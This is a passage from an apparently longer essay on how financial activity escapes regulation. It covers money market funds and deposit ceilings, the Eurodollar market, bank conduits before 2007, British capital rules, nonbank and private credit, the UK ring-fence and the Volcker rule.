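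Congress declined that plan too. The industry and the SEC argued that funds differed substantially from banks, and politicians at the time favoured deregulation and financial innovation. The funds' customers had also become a political force. *The New Money Market*, a Reason article sympathetic to the funds, describes a Utah bill to restrict them that narrowly failed after 7,000 of the state's 20,000 fund shareholders contacted their legislators. The historian Henderson argues in *To Regulate or Not to Regulate* that regulators had already narrowed their options in 1976, when they considered and rejected limits on the funds.

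These decisions support the view that leaks last because authorities permit them, but they explain the timing of this leak less well. Official permission allowed the funds to keep operating, but interest rates largely determined how much money moved into them. Savers had moved money out of deposits when rates rose in 1973 and 1974, before the 1976 decision, and they moved much of it back while the funds were still free to operate.

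### Lifting the ceilings

Regulators had begun to narrow the gap between capped deposit rates and market rates before the Fed tried to restrain money market funds. In June 1978, they let banks and thrifts sell six-month certificates that paid roughly the Treasury bill rate. The $10,000 minimum gave wealthier savers a better deal and made the treatment of everyone else harder to defend. Senator William Proxmire spoke of "discrimination against small savers", and consumer and retiree groups joined the campaign. In July 1979, regulators added a certificate with no minimum deposit but a term of at least 30 months.

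The banking act of March 1980 set a timetable for removing the ceilings by 1986. Congress removed them gradually because thrifts still held old mortgages at low rates and could not suddenly pay depositors the market rate. High interest rates soon made savers less patient, and a 1982 act created an account with no interest ceiling to compete directly with money market funds. The last ceilings on savings ended in March 1986, but Congress kept the ban on interest on demand deposits until 2011.

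Savers moved into the two new certificates faster than they had moved into the funds. By late 1980, the certificates held $462 billion, or 48% of small deposits, according to Drechsler and colleagues. Financial History (2024) puts the funds' assets that year at $76 billion, about a sixth as much. Before the certificates, the average rate on small deposits had never exceeded 6%, even when banks paid each other more than 12% for overnight loans. The ceilings had therefore kept most household savings in the regulated system at low rates until the authorities loosened them. The leak into the funds was small by comparison, but it helped end the ceilings because it gave banks a competitor whose rates they could not match and showed small savers that they could earn more.

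Money market funds survived the end of the ceilings, and their assets reached $1 trillion in 1997. Unlike banks, they still did not have to hold reserves that earned no interest, an advantage Volcker had wanted to remove. They also had years of experience and billions of dollars in existing accounts, so they no longer needed the gap between market rates and the ceilings to cover their startup costs.

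### The runs of 2008 and 2020

Money market funds promised a stable price without the deposit insurance that protects bank customers. Suppose a fund has 1,000 shares and assets worth $996. Each share is worth 99.6 cents, which the fund rounds to $1. If the holders of 500 shares withdraw at $1 each, $496 remains for the other 500 shares, or 99.2 cents a share, and the fund can no longer round up to $1. Shareholders who expect others to withdraw therefore have a reason to withdraw first.

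This happened on a large scale in September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund lost money on debt issued by the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, and its investors rushed to withdraw. The run spread, and investors took more than $400 billion out of prime funds, which hold government debt but also riskier assets such as commercial paper. Large companies that relied on the funds to buy their commercial paper then struggled to borrow.

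Money market funds could not normally borrow from the Fed, so the Fed used its emergency powers to lend to banks that bought commercial paper from the funds. It did so again when investors ran from the funds at the start of the pandemic in 2020. After 2008, the SEC had allowed funds to charge for withdrawals or suspend them during a run. In 2020, the prospect of these measures gave investors another reason to leave early and made the run worse, according to Federal Reserve History. The SEC largely removed the measures in 2023.

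In Goodhart's account, a panic sends money from unregulated firms back to banks. In these two panics, the Fed also supported firms outside the regulatory perimeter. Volcker had told Congress in 1981 that giving money market funds access to Fed services or federal insurance was neither necessary nor desirable, partly because it would seem to call for the full range of banking rules. The funds later received emergency support without most of those rules. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the 2008 run, said in 2023 that Congress should correct the law that normally lets the Fed lend only to banks.

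## The Eurodollar market

Money market funds gave small American savers a way around Regulation Q. Companies and foreign central banks already had one, because the interest rate ceilings didn't apply to dollar deposits in London or Milan. A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit at a bank or bank branch anywhere outside the United States, including Singapore. The name dates from the market's early years in Europe and has no connection with the euro.

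### How a dollar gets to London

Suppose a Swiss trading company has $10 million in a New York bank, and a London bank offers it a higher interest rate. The London bank has an account at the same New York bank. When the company moves its deposit, the New York bank transfers $10 million from the company's account to the London bank's. The London bank then lends the money to a Brazilian importer, who pays an oil supplier that also banks in New York.

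| Stage | New York bank owes | London bank holds | London bank owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | $10 million to the company | nothing | nothing |
| After the deposit | $10 million to the London bank | $10 million in New York | $10 million to the company |
| After the loan | $10 million to the oil supplier | a $10 million loan to the importer | $10 million to the company |

The New York bank owes $10 million at every stage, so the dollars never leave the United States. The company now holds a London bank's promise to pay it dollars, and American interest ceilings and reserve requirements did not cover that promise. *Eurodollar banking and currency internationalisation* (He and McCauley, 2012) describes a similar case with a Middle Eastern central bank as the depositor, and notes that such payments typically clear through American banks even when everyone involved is abroad.

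American rules left London banks plenty of room to compete. Until July 1963, American banks could pay at most 2.5% on deposits of three to six months, while their best customers paid 4.5% for loans, according to the Bank of England's June 1964 article *U.K. Banks' External Liabilities and Claims in Foreign Currencies*. At hypothetical rates of 3.5% on deposits and 4.25% on loans, a London bank would offer both depositors and borrowers a better deal and keep 0.75%. The extra overheads were minimal because banks' existing foreign exchange departments could do the work, so these banks' fixed cost in the break-even model was close to zero and the market could start small. But it dealt only in large sums, which kept households out.

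### Midland Bank's trade in 1955

Midland Bank, one of Britain's large high-street banks, began to take dollar deposits in mid-1955. It offered 1.875% a year for 30 days, more than American banks could legally pay. It sold the dollars for pounds straight away and at the same time agreed to buy dollars back when the deposit fell due. Dollars cost more under this forward contract than on the day, and the difference came to 2.125% a year. Midland therefore obtained pounds at

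1.875% + 2.125% = 4%

when Bank Rate, the Bank of England's official lending rate, stood at 4.5%. Restrepo-Echavarría and Grittayaphong (2022), in *Bretton Woods and the Growth of the Eurodollar Market*, take these figures from Schenk (1998), in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*. On £1 million for 30 days, the difference between 4% and 4.5% is about £410. The forward contract fixed the price of the dollars in advance, so Midland would not lose money if the dollar rose.

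This trade got around British restrictions as well as American ones. The British authorities were keeping credit tight, and an agreement among the big British banks limited the interest they could pay on domestic deposits. Schenk argues that high interest rates, this agreement and a change in access to the forward market together prompted Midland's innovation.

The business stayed small for two years. British banks' foreign-currency deposits from abroad were about £50 million in 1955 and £70 million at the end of 1957. In September 1957, the government tried to protect the pound by banning banks from using it to finance trade between countries outside the sterling area. Banks that specialised in such finance began to offer dollar loans instead. The Bank of England noted that the dollar market was firmly established by the time the government started to lift the restrictions in early 1959.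 Foreign-currency deposits from abroad had passed £1.3 billion by March 1964.

### Milan before London

Italian banks may have started dealing in Eurodollars before British banks, though many histories treat the Eurodollar as a British invention. *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* (2022) cites reports that Italian banks were borrowing dollars from other European banks in 1950 or 1951. It estimates that they held $66 million more in foreign-owned foreign-currency deposits than London banks in 1957, and $18 million more in 1958. London banks moved ahead by $116 million in 1959, mainly because American banks and British local authorities borrowed there.

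Italian banks could lend dollars to importers and exporters at interest rates several percentage points lower than on lire, because a cartel set the rates on lire loans but not on dollar loans, and because banks did not have to hold reserves against dollars that foreigners deposited with them. Some of the dollars came from a Soviet-owned bank in Paris, which, according to the Banque de France, wanted the best return on its balances. Depositors could also have other motives, such as keeping their names out of the American banking system.

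The Bank of Italy twice tried to stop the business. It banned such lending in October 1954 because the inflow was increasing the supply of lire, but soon gave way to complaints from companies. In 1960, after Swiss banks suddenly withdrew funds, it told Italian banks to pay off their net foreign debts. It lifted this restriction in February 1961, by which time it thought cheap foreign credit made Italian firms more competitive. Even when the market was tiny by later standards, the firms that borrowed through the channel helped to keep it open.

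### Growth in amount and share

Restrepo-Echavarría and Grittayaphong put the Eurodollar market at $75 billion in 1964 and $264 billion in 1969, in 2020 dollars, so it grew to about three and a half times its size. *Financial globalization as positive integration* (Braun, Krampf and Murau, 2020) gives a net size of $60 billion in 1970 and $400 billion in 1977, or roughly $400 billion and $1.7 trillion in 2020 dollars when converted with American consumer prices. The two pairs of figures probably differ in coverage, which may explain part of the jump between 1969 and 1970.

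*Unintentionally Co-creating the International Financial System* puts the market at more than $900 billion by 1980, or about $2.8 trillion in 2020 dollars. That total may include deposits between banks, which can count the same money several times as it passes from one bank to another. The figure shows that the market was very large by 1980, but it is a poor guide to how fast the market grew after 1977.

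The offshore share of dollar banking also grew, which is better evidence of leakage than growth in the amount. According to He and McCauley, banks outside the United States held 9% of the world's dollar bank claims on non-banks at the end of 1974. The share exceeded a third before the 2008 financial crisis and was about a quarter in mid-2010. Part of the rise since 1974 came from adding Caribbean centres to the statistics in 1983.

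At times, the market's growth closely followed the gap that American regulation created between domestic and offshore deposit rates. In July 1963, American regulators raised the ceiling on deposits of more than 90 days to 4%, and American banks began to pay nearly that much. Foreign-currency deposits from abroad at British banks then stopped growing, falling from £1,328 million in September to £1,308 million the following March. The Bank of England also listed other possible reasons for this, including bank failures abroad and a new Italian limit on foreign borrowing. In the 1990s, the offshore share levelled off after the Fed cut reserve requirements on large deposits to zero.

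The share rose again in the 2000s, even though the original American rules no longer gave banks much reason to go offshore. To explain this, He and McCauley point to a different rule. American and Canadian banks faced a limit on total assets relative to capital, but European banks did not. European banks could therefore use the same offshore offices that had served to avoid the earlier rules to borrow dollars from Americans and buy large amounts of American mortgage securities that regulators treated as safe.

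### American controls and American banks

In the 1960s, the United States paid out more dollars abroad than it took in, and foreign central banks could exchange their dollars for American gold. To slow the outflow of dollars, the government introduced the Interest Equalization Tax in 1963. Americans paid the tax when they bought foreign securities, which made it more expensive for foreigners to borrow in New York. In 1965 the government asked banks to limit their loans to foreigners, and in 1968 it restricted the money that companies could send to their overseas businesses.

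These measures made dollars outside the United States more valuable to anyone who wanted to borrow abroad. A foreign company could avoid the tax by borrowing from a London bank, and an American company could finance a factory in Germany without sending money from home. The controls helped expand a market that already existed. American banks had already increased their dollar borrowing abroad, mostly from their London branches, by as much as $670 million between April 1959 and June 1960.

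American banks used their London branches mainly to recover deposits they had lost because Regulation Q capped the interest they could pay. Suppose a company holds a $1 million certificate of deposit at a New York bank, and market rates rise above the cap. When the certificate matures, the company moves the money to the bank's London branch, which is allowed to pay the market rate. The branch lends it to the head office, which can lend it to the same American customers as before. He and McCauley call this a round trip because the money begins and ends with American residents.

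The Fed did not cap the interest a bank paid when it borrowed from its own foreign branches, and until October 1969 it required no reserves against such borrowing. Banks borrowed heavily this way in 1966 and 1969, when credit was tight at home. According to the Bank of England's *The euro-currency business of banks in London*, the United States' share of London banks' foreign-currency lending abroad rose from 23% at the end of 1963 to 49% at the end of 1969. Over the same period, American banks increased their London branches from nine to 29, and these branches' share of the London market rose from about a quarter to 54%. Goodhart later described banks moving business to affiliates outside the regulatory perimeter, and in this case the affiliates then lent to the parent inside it.

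In October 1969, the Fed required banks to hold reserves of 10% against borrowing from their foreign branches above their May average. A bank that borrowed an extra $100 could use only $90. At 10% interest, this raised the effective cost of the extra borrowing to 11.1%. Existing borrowing was exempt, much as existing money market fund assets were in 1980. The Fed raised its ceilings on deposit rates in January 1970, but even the new maximum of 7.5% was below market rates.

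### Escape from the rules

Economists usually say that banks and their customers used the Eurodollar market to escape rules that had become expensive, and that governments could do little about it. The early history supports this explanation. Bankers in Italy and Britain built similar businesses under different regulators, largely before officials understood them. The BIS began collecting statistics on the market only in 1963 and first defined a Eurodollar in its annual report for 1964.

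The growth of London's market also depended heavily on conditions in the United States. London banks' foreign-currency debts to overseas residents grew by more than 25% a year in 1964 and 1965, by nearly 50% a year from 1966 to 1968, and by 75% in 1969. The Bank of England observed that they grew fastest when American credit was tight. British permission hardly changed over those years, so it does not easily explain this pattern.

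Restrictions by individual countries tended to redirect the money. In 1969, several western European governments tried to discourage outflows of short-term funds, but London banks' deposits from the region kept rising all year. The Bank of England suspected that money from elsewhere was passing through Europe. Switzerland, the largest source, had not restricted short-term deposits. This suggests that even if British officials had banned the market instead of allowing it, they would have done little more than move it elsewhere, because a dollar deposit needs only one country willing to host it.

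### Permission and support

Many political economists give governments a much larger role. The Bank of England had the power to stop London banks from taking dollar deposits, and it used related powers to keep the business away from the British economy. It limited how much foreign currency banks could convert into pounds, and British residents needed permission to hold dollars. Its governor, Lord Cromer, told other central bankers in January 1964 that there was little contact between the Eurocurrency market and the domestic market. Britain had in effect moved the boundary of its controls so that foreigners could do business with one another in London while its own residents remained restricted. Schenk considers this combination of tight domestic rules and relative freedom for international finance London's main advantage.

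Braun and colleagues go further and argue that central banks helped build the market. Their evidence comes from the archives of the Standing Committee on the Euro-currency Market, which the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up at the BIS in Basel in April 1971. The committee initially suspected that offshore dollars were adding to inflation and weakening control over money at home.

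The committee soon discovered that its own members had supplied many of the dollars. A central bank could sell its American government bonds and deposit the proceeds with a commercial bank in the Eurodollar market, where they earned more interest. The BIS estimated that central banks provided 20% of the market's net funds. In June 1971, the members agreed to stop adding to these deposits, except for special reasons. They kept the agreement badly, and in early 1972 a senior official of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, suggested that they coordinate a move from other dollar assets into Eurodollar deposits.

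A proposal to regulate the market came closer to success. In a survey in early 1972, eight central banks said the market contributed to inflation, while Britain and Canada disagreed. The Bundesbank then proposed restrictions in every major country. The Bank of Italy suggested that willing members of the European Common Market form a "regulated area" and use reserve requirements to keep out unwanted funds. After BIS staff refined the proposals, an internal Bank of England memo called them "an entirely coherent framework". But the Bank of England opposed regulation, the evidence on inflation remained unclear, and in February 1973 the committee decided not to go ahead.

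Oil prices then quadrupled between October 1973 and March 1974, which gave governments a reason to want the Eurodollar market. Exporting countries had more dollars than they could spend, and many importers were short of them. The US Treasury wanted private banks to take the exporters' deposits and lend them to the importers. Bankers worried about making such large loans because no central bank had clearly promised to help them if depositors withdrew their money. In the summer of 1974, Herstatt, a German bank active in the Eurodollar market, failed, and the American bank Franklin National ran into serious trouble.

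That September, the central bank governors announced that they had no detailed rules for emergency lending, but that "means are available for that purpose and will be used if and when necessary". The magazine *Euromoney* reported this as a firm agreement to rescue banks. Someone later wrote on a copy in the BIS archive that this was an erroneous interpretation. Braun and colleagues argue that what the governors intended matters less than what bankers believed, and that the market could not have expanded so rapidly in the 1970s without the message of protection.

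Calling official support necessary seems too strong for the evidence. The market had more than tripled in the five years to 1969 without any official statement of support, although central banks were already depositing money in it. Official support better explains why private banks were willing to make huge loans to developing countries after 1973. This explanation concerns how large the market became, and it is compatible with the economists' account of how it began.

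### The last attempt at common rules

The idea of regulation returned when American inflation rose in the late 1970s. Multinational Monitor's *Regulate the Euromarket* (1980) argued that the Eurocurrency market left domestic banks to bear the burden of tight monetary policy. It quoted Senate testimony from December 1979, which warned that central banks could lose control of the money supply as the market grew relative to domestic ones. This is close to the argument that a regime leaks as the value inside it grows, except that here the growing value was already outside the regime.

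The Fed proposed that the main central banks jointly require reserves on Eurocurrency deposits. If the United States had acted alone, the rule would have raised costs for American banks and sent customers to their foreign competitors. But if a joint rule covered dollars and not German marks, depositors could still avoid it by switching to marks. In a Fed staff paper, *Reserve Requirements on Eurocurrency Deposits*, Henderson and Waldo (1980) studied how to avoid giving depositors a reason to switch currencies. Other central banks did not adopt the Fed's plan.

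The United States then copied the British arrangement of controlling residents' banking while leaving foreigners free. On 16 December 1980, the Federal Reserve's *Board seeks public comment on proposals to amend regulations respecting reserve requirements* (1980) set out rules that would let banks open international banking facilities, separate sets of accounts in American banks where foreigners could deposit and borrow without the usual reserve requirements and interest ceilings. The first opened in December 1981. A bank could now serve a Brazilian company from New York on terms similar to those in London, but it could not take deposits from an American household through the facility.

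### Whether the central banks could have stopped it

If the Eurodollar market was mainly an escape, some leakage was inevitable as long as American rules kept deposit rates below market rates and at least one other country accepted dollars. The United States could have reduced the leakage by raising the ceilings and paying interest on reserves, as the pause after July 1963 suggests. But closing the gap between domestic and offshore rates would not have brought all the business back. In mid-2010, long after the ceilings had gone, more than half of banks' offshore dollar claims were on borrowers outside the United States. Customers outside the United States have other reasons to use London, such as wanting to hold dollars without depending on an American bank.

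If states made the market, a different vote in Basel might have contained it. Central banks had a workable plan in 1973. Because dollar payments usually pass through American accounts, the US government also had an option that other governments lacked. It could have told American banks to close the accounts of foreign banks that refused to hold reserves. This would probably have reduced the leak but also made the dollar less useful abroad, and it might have pushed business into other currencies.

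The bargain would have been hard to sustain because every central bank had to keep to it while its own banks could earn money by breaking it. The same group had failed to keep its much simpler promise about deposits in 1971. Some offshore dollar market therefore seems to have been very hard to avoid, but its size in the 1970s depended on decisions that governments could have made differently. Those choices narrowed as the market grew. In 1971, the committee was considering whether to restrict the market, but by 1974 its members believed they would have to step in if the market ran short of money.

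## Shadow banking and the partitions built after 2008

The central banks that had failed to agree on reserves for offshore dollars later agreed on a common rule for bank capital. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that meets at the BIS, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The rule covered a bank's operations worldwide, so a bank could not escape it by booking a loan in London, but it could still move the loan to a company that did not count as part of the bank.

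### One loan inside and outside a bank

Capital is the money that a bank raises from its shareholders, who lose first if loans go bad and so expect a higher return than depositors and other lenders. Suppose a bank makes a $100 million loan and has to finance $8 million of it with capital. If shareholders demand five percentage points more than its lenders do, the requirement costs the bank $400,000 a year, or 0.4% of the loan.

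Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, used these assumptions to work out why banks moved assets into separate companies called conduits. Few banks reported their conduit earnings, but the figures from Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon come to about 0.1% of the assets a year. The table applies both numbers to the $100 million loan. The last column uses a 2004 US rule that cut the capital requirement for most conduit assets to a tenth of the normal level.

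| Per year | On the bank's balance sheet | In a conduit, no capital required | In a conduit, 2004 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $8 million | none | $0.8 million |
| Extra cost of capital | $400,000 | none | $40,000 |
| Income | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$300,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |

The wedge is therefore 0.36% to 0.4% of the loan. On these figures, a bank loses money by keeping the loan on its balance sheet whenever shareholders demand more than 1.25 percentage points extra. That could happen even if capital costs less than assumed here. Some economists think it does, because more capital makes a bank safer, so its shareholders should accept a lower return. The average conduit held $4.1 billion at the start of 2007, so moving its assets off the balance sheet saved roughly $15 million a year under the 2004 rule.

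### How a conduit worked

A conduit bought loans and securities with maturities of three to five years. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on those assets. The paper usually matured in 30 days or less, and the conduit repaid it by selling new paper. Economists call this shadow banking because it involves borrowing short and lending long, as a bank does, but outside the bank's balance sheet and under lighter rules.

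Money market funds and other cautious investors bought the paper because the bank behind the conduit guaranteed it. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay investors whatever happened to the assets. Supervisors required as much capital for that promise as for a loan on the bank's balance sheet. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank promised to repay only if the assets were not in default. In principle, this guarantee covered the risk that investors would stop buying new paper even though the assets were sound. Supervisors at first required no capital for it.

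Banks defined default so that the exception almost never applied. An asset might count as in default only after its credit rating fell below investment grade, or after late payments passed a set threshold. Both usually took longer than the few weeks until the paper matured. When bad news came, investors could decline to buy new paper and collect their money from the bank, which was left with the assets. The bank thus bore nearly the same risk as under a credit guarantee but had to hold only a fraction of the capital.

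American regulators could have closed this gap. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after it collapsed in 2001, the body that sets American accounting standards began to review conduits. In 2003 it told banks to put them back on their balance sheets. In July 2004, however, the bank regulators permanently excluded conduit assets from the calculation of risk-weighted capital and required capital against liquidity guarantees at only a tenth of the usual rate.

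American banks also faced a limit on total assets relative to capital. To keep conduits out of that calculation, they sold outside investors notes that absorbed the conduits' *expected* losses. Historical default rates were so low that these notes came to about 0.1% of the assets, according to an industry estimate. The banks kept the risk of larger losses. After Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper this way, less than $1 billion of their assets stayed on its balance sheet.

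The market's growth followed these decisions closely. It stalled in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and resumed in late 2004. Paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any others, and their banks set up no conduits. Acharya and colleagues also found that banks with less equity relative to their assets used liquidity guarantees more, but found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which saved no capital.

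This is good evidence that the wedge drove the leak and that regulators permitted it. It gives little support to the argument from size, because the market paused for three years while the regulatory outlook was uncertain and never started in two countries with large banks.

### The losses of 2007

In July 2007, $1.3 trillion of asset-backed commercial paper was outstanding, compared with $940 billion of US Treasury bills. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities because it could no longer value their assets. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate on overnight paper and the Fed's main rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors refused to buy new paper, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion.

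The guarantees then worked as investors had hoped. No paper with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted before the end of 2008. Some sponsors had offered weaker guarantees, and up to a sixth of the paper in those groups defaulted, but only 2.5% of paper across the whole market did. Assuming that conduit assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors $2 billion to $5 billion. They had no data on actual losses, so the totals are only indicative, but sponsors bore nearly all the losses under either assumption.

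Several banks had guaranteed more than they could easily absorb. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion of paper against the bank's core capital of $91 billion, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had issued $69 billion against $31 billion. Unlike a money market fund, which took both a saver's deposit and the duty to repay it away from the bank, a conduit took assets off the bank's books but left the bank with the duty to repay. The bank therefore still carried the risk that the regime was meant to contain, even though the activity had formally moved outside it.

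### How much lending moved when British rules tightened

A different kind of leak occurs when a bank cuts its lending to meet a capital rule and its customers borrow from someone else. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, measured this leak in Britain between 1998 and 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, set each bank its own minimum capital ratio, ranging from 8% to 23%, which it changed from time to time. The FSA based these ratios mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting and paid little attention to how fast the bank was lending, so a later change in lending was probably an effect of the new ratio rather than a reason for it.

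The FSA's minimums covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, 104 in all, but not 173 foreign branches, which are legally part of a bank abroad and follow its home country's rules. Home countries typically required 8%, while the British average was about 11%. A company in Manchester could borrow from either kind.

When the FSA raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, growth in its lending to companies outside finance fell by 5.7 to 8 points in total. To see whether branches filled the gap, Aiyar and colleagues matched each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. For every point by which higher requirements reduced those banks' lending growth, the branch's own growth rose by about three points. The average branch was small, however, with £630 million of lending against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. The share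 of the cut that branches replaced was therefore about

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 33%

For every £100 million that regulated banks cut from their lending, branches lent about £33 million more, offsetting about a third of the cut. That share is based on an average of six estimates, which individually would put it between 30% and 36%. The true leak was probably larger, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds, and the study counted neither. It also did not cover lending to households.

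A policy can still work despite a partial leak like this one, as in Bengui and Bianchi's model. Basel III, the capital agreement that followed the 2008 crisis, also provides a remedy that the central banks of the 1970s could not agree on. A country can raise its capital requirements during a credit boom, and other countries' supervisors then apply the increase to their own banks' loans there. This should close the gap for branches but not for bond markets or nonbank lenders.

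### The size of nonbank finance

Those other lenders belong to the nonbank financial sector. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, puts the sector's assets at $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world total, in its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025). Banks held $191.3 trillion, or 38%, and central banks and public institutions held the rest. Nonbank assets grew by 9.4% that year and bank assets by 4.7%.

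The longer record doesn't support reading these figures as a flight from bank regulation. Banks grew slightly faster than nonbanks from 2018 to 2023, by 6.3% a year against 5.9%, and the nonbank share in 2024 was close to its level before the pandemic. Rising asset prices also explain much of the nonbank growth in 2024. The assets of equity funds rose by 22.4%, and more than 85% of that increase came from higher valuations rather than from money moving into the funds.

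Many nonbanks are regulated. Insurers must hold capital against the policies they sell, pension funds have their own supervisors, and money market funds and stockbrokers answer to securities regulators. Much of their business was never inside the banking perimeter, so it cannot have leaked out.

For this reason the Financial Stability Board also publishes a narrower measure, which counts only nonbank entities whose lending may create risks like a bank's. It came to $76.3 trillion at the end of 2024, or 15.4% of financial assets, up 12.7% from a year earlier. The table shows its main parts.

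| Activity | Assets | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funds whose investors could rush to withdraw | $58.1 trillion | 15.1% |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | $6.1 trillion | 5.5% |
| Securitisation | $5.3 trillion | 4.3% |
| Broking and dealing that depends on short-term funding | $4.9 trillion | 5.8% |

Even this measure is an imperfect guide to leakage. National authorities classify entities as if there were no safeguards, so a bond fund counts in full even if it can limit withdrawals in a panic. But the figures leave out entities that supervisors already consolidate into banking groups. The modern entities most like the old conduits are in the securitisation row, which is among the slower-growing parts.

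### Private credit

Private credit falls mostly outside the narrow measure, although it competes directly with bank lending. A private credit fund raises money from investors such as pension funds and insurers and lends it to companies on terms negotiated with each borrower. Most of these funds don't let investors withdraw at will and don't rely on short-term borrowing, so they are much less exposed to runs than the conduits were. They also don't have to meet bank capital requirements, which gives them an advantage over banks on loans where those requirements are high.

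Supervisors don't know how large this market is. The national authorities that supplied estimates to the Financial Stability Board could identify about $0.5 trillion, while commercial data providers put the total at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Some authorities supplied no figures. The others had no standard definition, and many could see that an insurer or a fund held a loan but not whether it had made the loan or bought it from a bank. When it announced the report, the Financial Stability Board (2025) called these limitations "severe".

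The gap in the data matters because private credit may still depend on banks. Banks lend to nonbanks, hold their deposits and trade with them. In his article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pessoa warns that trouble at a fund could reach a well-capitalised bank through these links, and he wants supervisors to map them in ordinary times. If a bank lends $60 million to a fund that makes $100 million of loans, the loans are off the bank's balance sheet, but the bank still bears part of their risk. This is a milder version of the conduit because the fund's investors absorb the first $40 million of losses. Without better data, nobody can tell how much of private credit works this way.

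### Britain's ring-fence

After the crisis, some governments also set boundaries inside banking groups. An official commission under the economist John Vickers proposed in 2011 that British banks separate their high-street business from their investment banking, and Parliament made this law in 2013. From January 2019, any group with more than £25 billion of deposits from individuals and small businesses had to keep them in a legally separate bank with its own board and capital. This ring-fenced bank may also process payments and lend to households and companies. With some exceptions, such as hedging its own risks, it may not trade securities for itself or lend to other financial firms. It must deal with the rest of its group on the terms it would use with an unrelated company.

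The ring-fence creates a gap in funding costs because household deposits are a cheap source of money. Before 2019, a banking group could use them to help finance its investment bank. Afterwards, the investment bank had to borrow more from the markets, while the ring-fenced bank could use its deposits only for permitted business.

Chavaz and Elliott, economists at the Bank of England, found in *Separating retail and investment banking* (2020) that the banking groups affected by the ring-fence used more of their deposits for British mortgages and pulled back from credit lines and underwriting for large companies. Mortgages became cheaper. Smaller lenders lost ground to the big groups and responded by taking more risk. The deposits therefore appear to have stayed inside the ring-fence, but some of the risk moved to lenders outside it.

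The American bank Goldman Sachs limited its own growth to stay outside the regime. Its online bank, Marcus, had attracted British savers with high interest rates. In June 2020, as deposits approached the £25 billion threshold, it stopped accepting new customers. Crossing the threshold would have required Goldman to set up a separate bank, at a large and immediate fixed cost. In the break-even model, a firm bears the fixed cost when it leaves a regime. Here the cost came from joining one, which gave a firm outside the regime a reason to stay small.

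The authorities have relaxed the ring-fence several times. When the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, HSBC bought it for £1, and the government exempted it from some of the rules so that HSBC's ring-fenced bank could supply it with cash. In February 2025, after an independent review, the Treasury raised the deposit threshold to £35 billion and exempted groups with little investment banking. British consumer prices had risen by about 35% since Parliament approved the £25 billion figure in 2014, so most of the increase made up for inflation.

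In April 2025 the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK urged the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, to go further and abolish the ring-fencing regime, arguing that it tied up money they could lend to businesses. Barclays, which has a large investment bank and might seem to have the most to gain, did not join them. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, defended the ring-fence. In July Reeves announced a further review to make it less restrictive while continuing to protect depositors.

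### The Volcker rule

The United States separated activities instead of deposits. Paul Volcker, the former Fed chairman, argued after the crisis that banks with a public safety net should not gamble for their own profit. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore banned them from proprietary trading, which means trading securities for their own gain rather than for customers. It also limited a bank's stake in any hedge fund or private equity fund to 3% of the fund once it is established, and the total of all such stakes to 3% of the bank's core capital. Banks had to comply with most of these restrictions by July 2015.

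The Volcker rule is hard to apply because it depends on a trader's purpose. Suppose a bank buys $10 million of bonds from a client. If it plans to sell them to the next client who wants them, it is making a market, which the rule allows. If it keeps them because it expects the price to rise, it is trading for itself, which the rule bans. The purchase looks the same in both cases. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades in London that it had described as hedging, another permitted activity, and regulators responded by tightening the planned conditions for hedging.

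Some trading moved out of the banks before the rule took effect. The investment firm KKR hired a team of Goldman's proprietary traders in 2010, and a trading group at Morgan Stanley became an independent firm a few years later. Congress wanted banks to give up this business, so neither move was leakage in the sense used here. Leakage would mean that banks kept making the same bets under another name, or carried the risk by lending to the firms that now made them.

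*Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (Keppo and Korte, 2018) found that banks affected by the Volcker Rule shrank their trading books more than other banks did after the rule was announced. But their overall risk did not fall, and there were signs that they hedged less. This suggests that when a rule restricts one way of taking risk, a bank with a target for total risk can still reach it in other ways.

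The Volcker Rule also reduced some trading that Congress had meant to protect. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018), in *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress*, studied corporate bonds just after a downgrade, when many investors have to sell. Dealers under the rule bought fewer of these bonds than before. Dealers outside it bought more but, like the foreign branches in Britain, replaced only part of what the regulated firms had stopped doing, so the bonds became harder to sell.

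Congress and the regulators loosened the rule in three steps:

- In 2018, Congress exempted most banks with no more than $10 billion of assets, provided that their trading assets and liabilities were no more than 5% of the total.
- In 2019, the regulators reserved the strictest compliance duties for banks with at least $20 billion of trading assets and liabilities. They also dropped a presumption that any position held for less than 60 days was proprietary trading.
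- In 2020, they let banks invest in more kinds of funds, including funds that make loans.

Since the last change, the Volcker rule has allowed a bank to own part of a private credit fund whose loans the bank might once have made itself.

### Lobbying and evasion

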